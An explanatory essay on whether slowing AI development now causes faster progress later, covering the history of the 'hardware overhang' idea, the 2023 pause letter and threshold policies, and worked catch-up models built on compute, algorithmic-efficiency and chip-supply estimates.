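# Does Slowing AI Now Speed It Up Later?

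## The claim that slowing AI now speeds it up later

A common objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that the delay will not last. According to this argument, chips get cheaper and methods improve during the slowdown, so when it ends, developers advance faster than before and make up much of the lost time. In some versions, they end up further ahead than they would have been without the slowdown.

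The objection appears in at least four debates. Forecasters use the term *hardware overhang* for the possibility that, if someone writes the first human-level program late, the world may already have enough computers to run thousands of copies of it on the first day. In March 2023, an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and opponents made the related argument that developers could jump to much larger models afterwards. The third debate is about *threshold policies*, which halt development or release at a specified level of capability or risk until specified safeguards are in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted one in September 2023. The worry is that a company that stops at its threshold gives rivals time to catch up and must then race harder. Finally, the United States has restricted sales of advanced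 AI chips to China since October 2022, and critics say this pushes Chinese firms to build their own.

All of these measures are *restraints* because they keep AI development slower than it would otherwise be. The *release* is when a restraint ends, loosens or fails because somebody evades it. Development could surge after release through *accumulation*, where inputs that the restraint doesn't limit, such as the world's stock of chips, keep growing until developers are free to use them. It could also surge through *reaction*, where the restraint drives people to invest in substitutes or more efficient methods. Talk of overhang is nearly always about accumulation, while the argument about China is mostly about reaction.

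### Compute, efficiency and the frontier

Compute means computing power, or the amount of arithmetic a job takes. A language model such as GPT-4 is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, software runs the model over huge amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Training compute is the arithmetic this takes. Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run the finished model for a user, and a single answer takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

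Two rough estimates show how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, cost about $5 million in compute, and that running it cost about a dollar for 500 pages of text. The training budget would therefore have paid for about 2.5 billion pages. A reader commenting on Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), an essay for the forecasting group AI Impacts, guessed that GPT-4 took 10,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work) to train and about eight to run. If that is roughly right, the training machines could run more than a thousand copies of GPT-4 the day after training finished, even without a pause in AI development.

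More training compute has so far meant more capable models. It lets developers train a larger network on more text, which reduces the error in predicting text along a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Practical abilities also improve as prediction does, though less regularly. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples.

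AI developers make progress through better methods as well as more chips. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a method gets out of a given amount of arithmetic. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency, so a developer who buys four times the chips and finds a method that needs a third of the arithmetic has twelve times the effective compute. *The longest training run*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, lists better hardware, rising investment and more efficient algorithms as the ways to increase it. The research group Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year.

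With growth of this kind, a developer who waits loses less ground than the length of the delay suggests. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that training runs of large models are unlikely to last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake a longer run. This advantage of starting later holds only if someone keeps improving chips and algorithms in the meantime, which depends on what a restraint forbids.

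The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. An *overhang*, in the general sense, is a gap between the capability developers have and what they could quickly reach with resources already available. The term has also had narrower meanings, and people still confuse two of them.

### Hardware waiting for a program

The older meaning goes back to a conference talk in October 2010. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed a forecast, then popular among AI researchers, that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades. The software would follow within about two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. "Singularity" here means a runaway growth of machine intelligence in which AI systems improve AI.

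The weak step is the assumption that cheap hardware will speed up progress in software. Sandberg wrote in his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without any comparable leap in machine intelligence. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that people have to run one after another. If so, ten thousand researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten years.

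The two then argued by cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as some project can just about afford to run it on one of the largest machines of the day, with little computing power left over for a second copy. Progress after that can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware goes on improving for years after it is good enough, and when the missing insight comes, the program can run at once in many copies, much faster, or in a bigger version. So the change should be gradual if the breakthrough comes early and abrupt if it comes late. *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page by AI Impacts, uses the term in the same sense, for a situation in which a large number of powerful AI systems probably exist as soon as one does. Without an overhang, the first system would be very expensive and such systems would stay rare.

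In this scenario, the software is late because it is hard to write, not because anyone has restrained AI. The remedies Sandberg considered look odd beside the present debate: find the software sooner, speed up the emulation of human brains on computers, or perhaps even deliberately slow Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips (though "who would want to slow down Moore's law?"). The original argument was therefore a reason to slow chips and speed up software. It could not serve as a general case against slowing AI, since restraining chips would shrink the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg feared.

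Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made the same point about speed: if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it exists there may be hardware that can run AIs far faster than human thought. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The wiki entry *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines an overhang as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. This definition emphasizes inefficient algorithms more than unused hardware.

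The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort people apply divided by how hard the system is to improve. Hardware may make improvement easy, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. In this version, extra hardware can enlarge a single project, whereas Shulman and Sandberg had stressed in 2010 how many copies could run.

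One participant in the reading group objected that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project would already have bought it by the time it reached human level. Under ordinary conditions this seems right, and the enormous sums that AI companies now spend on data centres support it. But the objection assumes that the project is free to buy and use the hardware, and a restraint may prevent either.

### Altman's case for starting sooner

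By 2020 the overhang that worried people had a different cause. Jones described an overhang as a time when the ability to build transformative AI has existed for a while but nobody has noticed. Jones thought GPT-3's success would make the large technology companies notice. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a billion-dollar project to scale GPT-3 up a hundredfold was well within reach, perhaps within months. In this kind of overhang, the spare resources go into *training* a bigger model.

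Scaling was slower than forecast. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 32 months after the forecast, and a commenter in a 2024 discussion of overhang estimated that it used less than 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. Companies could afford larger models but did not build them right away, perhaps partly because, as one of Jones's readers argued at the time, Google's research groups did not believe that scale alone would work.

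In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February, Sam Altman (2023), the chief executive of OpenAI, considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) would arrive soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful systems would be slow or fast. Altman wrote that, of the four combinations, many at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest. Coordination seemed easier on shorter timelines, and a slow takeoff seemed more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Altman also expected that it would be important for developers to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models.

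Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one objected that if AGI came soon, it would come while companies could still spend much more, which is when the overhang is largest. Another thought he meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "ten years" could mean that researchers work for ten years and succeed at the end, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. Only the second case involves a restraint. Within a week of Altman's essay, someone had published a post on the forum titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*.

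Critics have also accused Altman of inconsistency. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* contrasts the passage on overhang with his later plans to expand chip production. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy, its author added that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, conclude on their book's website that the argument was an excuse. The charge is strong if Altman meant overhang in the older sense, in which every extra chip adds room for another copy of an AI. It is weaker under the newer meaning, because a company that trains on its chips as they arrive is not building up a reserve. Either way, Altman's motives are not evidence of whether a delay would produce a surge.

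### The 2023 letter and the newer meaning

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, less than four weeks after Altman's essay. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. It quoted Altman's sentence about limiting the growth of compute and added, "We agree. That point is now." More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

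The signatories wanted to pause only large training runs, and said expressly that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted research to continue on making existing systems more accurate and safer, and they did not ask chip makers to slow down. A cap on large training runs while other research and chip development continue is close to an ideal case for accumulation.

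Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, argued in Twitter threads that the letter's ban would block larger models but let algorithms keep improving, creating a "hardware overhang". A reader summarised the threads under an essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI. Barnett argued that progress is normally incremental because no company can make its training runs a million times larger in a short period, but that this might no longer hold after a long ban. Barnett also expected that supporters would keep extending the ban for fear of a sudden jump, and that each extension would make the jump larger.

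The essay supported slowing AI but argued that the letter could backfire because of competition. OpenAI was perhaps the only company able to train beyond GPT-4 within six months. If it alone had to stop, others could use the time to build models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then start a larger training run than it had planned. The essay favored auditing each new generation of models and pausing when the next one could make humans obsolete.

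By the end of the year, writers had defined the new usage. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the concern with a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, which then ends completely. Stein-Perlman measures an overhang by how far the top developers could raise the abilities of their models in a short time "if they wanted to and were allowed to". Shulman and Sandberg's account did not include the condition that developers be allowed to do so.

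| | Older meaning | Newer meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What holds AI back | Nobody knows how to write the program | A rule forbids large training runs |
| What builds up meanwhile | Computers able to run the program | Chips, money and better algorithms for training |
| What follows | Many copies run at once | Developers train much larger models |
| How soon | Immediately | After a new training run, which can take months |

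("Capability overhang", a phrase now in wide use, often means abilities of already released models that their users have not yet exploited, which is a different matter.)

Both meanings involve idle hardware, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Copying a finished program is quick and certain to work, whereas training a model far larger than any before it is an engineering project that can go wrong. Stein-Perlman suspects a lab would train such a model less well without first practicing on intermediate sizes. Stein-Perlman also thinks the objection is "far too strong" as a general claim against slowing AI, since it clearly does not apply to measures such as raising the cost of compute.

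The buildup also depends on how long the pause lasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, and all of that growth had continued behind the cap, the letter's six-month pause would have built up about a threefold increase. Barnett's factor of a million would take six years at that rate. The commenter who compared GPT-3 with GPT-4, writing under *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), expected faster growth. They estimated that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute, and that better algorithms would raise the gain to 4,096-fold. The 64-fold gain requires the price of compute to halve every six months. If it halved every two years, as in Moore's law, the same money would buy less than three times as much.

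## What a later surge would look like, with a worked calculation

Unused computing power does not produce a surge by itself. Developers must be able to use it, and a rule must stop preventing them. Spelled out, the argument that slowing AI now speeds it up later has four premises:

1. Something useful for building AI keeps growing during the restraint, or starts growing because of it.
2. Developers can turn it into more capable models quickly.
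3. The restraint ends, or developers evade it.
4. The fast stretch that follows is worse than the progress it replaced.

The premise about growth has two versions, accumulation and reaction. Under accumulation, chips and methods improve no faster than they would have without a slowdown, so developers can at most catch up to where they would have been, whereas reaction can take them further.

According to Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the policy suddenly ends or fails (release) and progress can largely catch up (conversion). A cap that nobody can evade and nobody repeals produces no surge, however many chips accumulate, and a cap that rises in small steps brings those chips into use slowly.

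The premise that the fast stretch is worse involves a value judgement as well as a forecast. To assess it, people have to compare two years' worth of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by a jump. Those who say a pause would make AI more dangerous need this premise, unlike those who oppose a pause because it would sacrifice a lot to gain very little time.

### Four outcomes

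*Net delay* is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the restraint. The *catch-up share* is the part of the restraint's length that developers later win back. If a two-year pause leaves them one year behind, the net delay is one year and the catch-up share is 0.5. A restraint that ends can have four outcomes:

- No catch-up (a share of 0): progress resumes at its old speed and the whole delay lasts.
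- Partial catch-up (between 0 and 1): developers win back some of the time.
- Full catch-up (a share of 1): they return to the path they would have been on.
- Overshoot (above 1): they end up ahead of that path.

AI Impacts drew the first three as curves on a graph. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay between no catch-up and full catch-up, but didn't know where. The graph leaves out overshoot, which makes sense for an essay about stored-up compute. Overshoot matters more in the dispute over chip exports to China.

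### A two-year pause, worked through

This model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that without a restraint, the frontier advances at a constant rate g, and that a pause stops it for a time T. During the pause, the inputs to AI development keep growing at a fraction c of their normal rate. After the pause ends, developers take a time s to convert this stored growth into capability, while ordinary progress continues.

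If we measure capability in years of normal progress, developers store up cT years of it during the pause. In the conversion period, they gain that amount plus the s years of progress they would have made anyway, so their average speed is g(1 + cT/s). By the end, T + s years have passed, but the frontier has advanced by only cT + s. The difference, (1 − c)T, is the net delay. The catch-up share equals c if developers eventually use everything they stored.

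Take a pause of two years in which inputs grow at half their normal rate, followed by six months of conversion. Developers have stored one year of progress when the pause ends. Over the next six months they make a year and a half of progress, which is three times the normal speed. After that they advance at the old rate and stay one year behind. Other values of c, with the same pause and the same six months of conversion, give very different results:

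| Share of input growth that continues (c) | Net delay | Speed during the six months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | normal |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 3 times normal |
| 1 | none | 5 times normal |
| 1.25 | 6 months ahead | 6 times normal |

The last row requires inputs to grow faster during the pause than they would have without it, so only reaction can produce it. Developers then catch up about five months after release and move ahead.

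The net delay in the table applies to capabilities that arrive after the catch-up ends. Capabilities that arrive before then are delayed longer. With c at 0.5, a capability that developers would have reached one month into the pause arrives almost two years late, and one they would have reached after a year arrives 16 months late. The claim that the pause delays AI by a year is therefore incomplete unless someone says which capability it refers to.

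In the model, the time a delay buys depends on c and T, while the speed of progress afterwards also depends on s, so these are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Suppose only a tenth of input growth continues during the two years, but developers can use it all within a month afterwards. Progress then runs at 3.4 times normal speed for that month, which would look alarming, but almost 22 months of the delay remain. Now suppose all input growth continues, but conversion takes ten years. Progress is then only 20% faster than normal, which nobody would call a surge, but the delay eventually disappears. A critic therefore can't show that a pause would be futile just by showing that development would be fast afterwards. Even if much of the delay would last, there could still be a dangerous few months.

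The model treats all developers as one and assumes that what they stored loses none of its value. It also takes c as given, although the restraint affects it. New AI models bring in revenue, investment, researchers and usage data, which all help to build the next model. AI Impacts concludes that full catch-up is less realistic than it would otherwise seem, because a pause interrupts these feedback loops.

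### AI that speeds up its own development

The calculation's most serious omission is that AI now helps to build AI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to expect fully automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). With this feedback, g rises as models improve, so the effect of a restraint depends heavily on whether it keeps the newest models out of research.

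One proposal that would do that came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in November 2026 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The net delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new model and each one delays work on later models. With a 60-day wait, the delay is still only about four months because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

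The same group's model gives almost the opposite result for a restraint that doesn't affect the feedback. Anthropic also decided to delay pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a catch-up share of about 0.94, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, so finding that a company's voluntary step causes only a short delay suits its case. But the simple model also predicts a short delay when a restraint stops one activity and leaves nearly every input growing.

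Feedback could also make progress after release faster than g(1 + cT/s). Chips that pile up during a pause could later run large numbers of virtual researchers, which would shorten the conversion time and raise the normal rate. It is unclear how large this effect would be. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that even millions of virtual researchers may be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. Sandberg made a similar point about human researchers in 2010.

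### Testing the 32,000-fold estimate

The forum commenter who expected better chips and algorithms to produce a 4,096-fold gain over a three-year pause also expected companies to be willing to spend more as the economic value of AI became obvious. The largest training runs had been growing threefold a year, but the commenter conservatively assumed that spending on a single run would double every year. Over three years, that multiplies the gain by eight, to about 32,000-fold. The commenter called this a "large discontinuous change", the kind of jump people fear from an overhang.

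Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes estimates for all three factors. Putting its latest figures in place of the commenter's gives this:

| Factor | Commenter, per year | Over three years | Epoch AI, per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 4× | 64× | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4× | 64× | 10× | 1,000× |
| Spending on a training run | 2× | 8× | 3.5× | 43× |
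| Product | 32× | about 32,000× | 52× | about 140,000× |

The total goes up, even though the commenter's figure for hardware was about nineteen times too high. The commenter assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold gain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is about 3.3-fold over three years. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, up to the end of 2025, by what buyers spent on them. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold over three years, so even its upper end is far below 64-fold.

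Gains per chip are larger than gains per dollar because better chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which over nine years is also about 49% a year. But the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation. A six-month pause could fall entirely within a flat period or include most of a jump.

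The 3.5-fold figure for spending is also from Epoch AI and is the yearly growth in the cost of training frontier models. It fits the other measurements, because 1.49 times 3.5 is 5.2 and the compute used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An older Epoch AI estimate of cost growth since 2016 was 2.4-fold a year, which would make the factor 14 instead of 43.

But spending fits oddly in an overhang. Chips and algorithms can accumulate during a pause, whereas a company's willingness to spend depends on revenue and investors' hopes, both of which a pause could weaken. Spending on a training run would rise from $1 billion today to $43 billion after three years of such growth. By comparison, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure ran at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

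Even without a pause, the trend may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow by taking a larger share. After that, fourfold yearly growth in their compute would require the whole industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

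### Why algorithms decide the answer

Algorithmic efficiency contributes more than the other two factors together, and it is by far the least certain. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The commenter's figure of fourfold a year is well inside that interval. Over three years, the uncertainty in this factor alone makes the total range from about 1,100-fold to about 18 million-fold.

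Other estimates vary just as widely. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that they attribute only about threefold of that to algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The same essay cites Amodei's guess of fourfold. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the figure might be sixtyfold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Forethought estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would leave only a factor of two for algorithms if training compute grows fivefold.

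One problem is that most of these studies track how quickly the compute needed to reach an *existing* level of capability falls. Some of that fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but somebody had to build the larger model first. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities without letting developers reach new ones with the same compute. It would help followers during a pause much more than it would raise the frontier afterwards.

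The factors in the table may not be independent either. One study that Ho discusses compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent frontier models gave a combined gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from two innovations that matter more as training runs grow. That extrapolation is very speculative because it spans five orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, some of what looks like steady invention is a by-product of scaling up, and it would not appear while a cap held training runs at a fixed size. After the cap was lifted, developers could get that part of the gain only by doing larger runs. They would also have had less chance to find new methods under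 the cap, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

### How much of the pause developers would win back

At the same growth rates, effective compute would also rise 140,000-fold in three years without a pause, so we can learn little about a pause's effect from the size of the product, whether 32,000 or 140,000. By multiplying ordinary growth rates, the commenter assumed that the pause would slow nothing except the training runs, which is the case c = 1. The net delay depends on how much of the ordinary growth continues.

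The rates in the table allow a rough answer, if each doubling of effective compute is worth about the same amount of progress. In that case c is the logarithm of the growth that continues divided by the logarithm of the growth that would have happened. For a three-year pause, the net delays are roughly these:

| What keeps growing during the pause | Net delay, algorithms at 10× a year | Net delay, algorithms at 3× a year |
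|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar only | 32 months | 31 months |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending | 11 months | 16 months |
| Chips, algorithms, and spending at 1.7× a year | 7 months | 9 months |
| All three at full speed | none | none |

The 1.7 in the third row is the recent growth in the large cloud companies' capital spending. The row covers the case where these companies keep buying chips to run existing models and can switch those chips to training when the slowdown ends.

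Cheaper chips, the "hardware" in hardware overhang, would recover only four or five months of the three years. For the delay to shrink to less than a year, algorithmic research also has to continue at close to full speed, and in the slower of the two cases spending has to keep rising. A restraint can affect both research and spending. If a cap on large training runs limited three years of algorithmic research to what eighteen months would normally achieve, the net delay with flat spending would be about 22 months instead of 11, even at Ho's tenfold rate.

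## Whether computing power saved up during a pause turns into fast progress

The calculation so far assumes that developers can save up chips and methods during a pause and use them afterwards. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts describes two simplified models, full catch-up and no catch-up, of what happens when a leading company stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes. A company that pauses alone for a year keeps its lead under full catch-up but loses a year of it under no catch-up.

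Two similar models concern money. In one, a company can turn any amount of money into compute, and capability depends only on compute. In the other, spending on a training run far larger than any before it is almost entirely wasted. The truth is presumably in between. To help judge where, Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with a run the size of GPT-4's.

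*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much compute developers saved through improvements made between 2012 and 2023. By far the biggest saving came from the transformer, which researchers already had in 2018. The other improvements reduced the compute needed roughly tenfold, with a 3.7-fold saving from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text and a 2.6-fold saving from a collection of smaller changes. So a training run with GPT-4's compute in 2018 might have done about as well as a later run with a tenth as much. That would still have beaten GPT-3, which used perhaps a sixtieth of GPT-4's compute.

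This favours the catch-up model, but the estimate is generous. It comes from training runs much smaller than GPT-4's, and the gain from balancing model size with the amount of training text grows with scale. It leaves out later techniques such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It also depends on engineers in 2018 having been able to keep such a run from failing.

A pause would also interrupt the feedback from each model to the next, and the revenue at stake is large. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026, largely because of its coding tool. Stein-Perlman also points to an opposite effect, since alarming capabilities may turn the public and governments against AI, and a pause would postpone that reaction too.

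### Whether chip makers would keep building

The hardware part of the overhang argument depends on companies such as Nvidia continuing to improve and make chips while a rule keeps their largest customers from using them for bigger models. Sceptics point out that chip makers invest according to the orders they expect. These companies were cautious enough to cause a shortage during a boom, so a pause might make them even more cautious. The usual reply is that Nvidia sold graphics processors to video gamers long before the AI boom, and that people would still need chips to run the models they already had.

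The point about other customers is now weaker. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, so sales of phones and personal computers could have funded much of the progress in manufacturing. But the same four companies used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. If AI orders had collapsed, suppliers would have lost nearly all their sales of both.

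AI has since become the main use for the newest logic chips as well. Chiam and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the 3-nanometre output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. They expect that share to reach 86% in 2027. High-performance computing, a category that includes more than AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026).

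A cap on large training runs probably wouldn't make chip orders collapse, because the chips that train models can also run them. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that everything was already rented. Even Nvidia's Hopper processors, almost two generations old, were getting more expensive to rent. Demand for existing models could keep chip factories busy for a year or two. Demand after that is harder to predict, since much of the investment depends on the expectation of better models. A limit on total compute, or a ban on new data centres, would directly reduce demand for chips, so much less computing power would accumulate.

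Companies have also made spending commitments that a pause could not easily undo. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, with Alphabet alone accounting for more than $1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Chips are easier to cancel, because factories make the logic part of an AI chip only about 16 weeks before shipment. In a long pause, buildings and power supplies would therefore accumulate more reliably than chips.

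Some better chips are coming with or without a pause. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that TSMC told investors in October that it had about 25 construction projects under way and expected volume production with a new process, A14, in 2028. But an overhang also depends on how many chips people make. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold during a two-year pause, and chips made during the pause would provide about nine-tenths of the computing power available at the end.

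### How long new capacity takes

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead time, meaning the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it. Larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting processors | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying processors | about 6 months |
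| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that until around 2035. It reasoned partly that investors would scale up tenfold at a time and wait for returns before each increase, but the $3 trillion in commitments suggests that they are less patient than that. Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as much as it expected.

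Because data centres take time to build, computing capacity can jump when a pause ends and then stall. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build, and a three-year pause stops companies from starting new ones but lets them finish those under way. When the pause ends, the companies can immediately use two years' worth of extra capacity, but they then wait two years for the next data centre. By the end of that wait, they are a full three years behind where they would have been without the pause. Someone who looked only at the first few months after the pause would conclude that it had caused little delay.

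### When compute grows half as fast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over much the same period, the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

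Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra compute helps research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows toward zero, because each further gain takes more experiments than the last.

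The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of training compute plus the rate at which algorithms improve. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, so that a company that used to quadruple its compute every year now doubles it. Algorithms will eventually improve half as fast too, and the time horizon will then grow at half its previous rate. Slower compute growth reduces progress in two ways, because training runs are smaller than they would have been and because researchers do fewer experiments.

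This proportionality holds only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for models of several sizes, so the differences within a family mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within groups across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for Llama models of every size being trained on the same amount of text.

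The test is only weak evidence, because the Qwen time horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks and METR measured Llama less carefully than usual. The line also levels off slightly among the largest models, so returns to compute may diminish.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a model with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If there are diminishing returns, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

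Progress is already faster than the trend these forecasts start from. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the paper's data. Changes to METR's tasks may explain part of the difference. But the model can produce such an acceleration only if compute also grows about twice as fast, and there is no sign of that in frontier training runs. A more likely cause is AI's growing help with research, which the model doesn't include.

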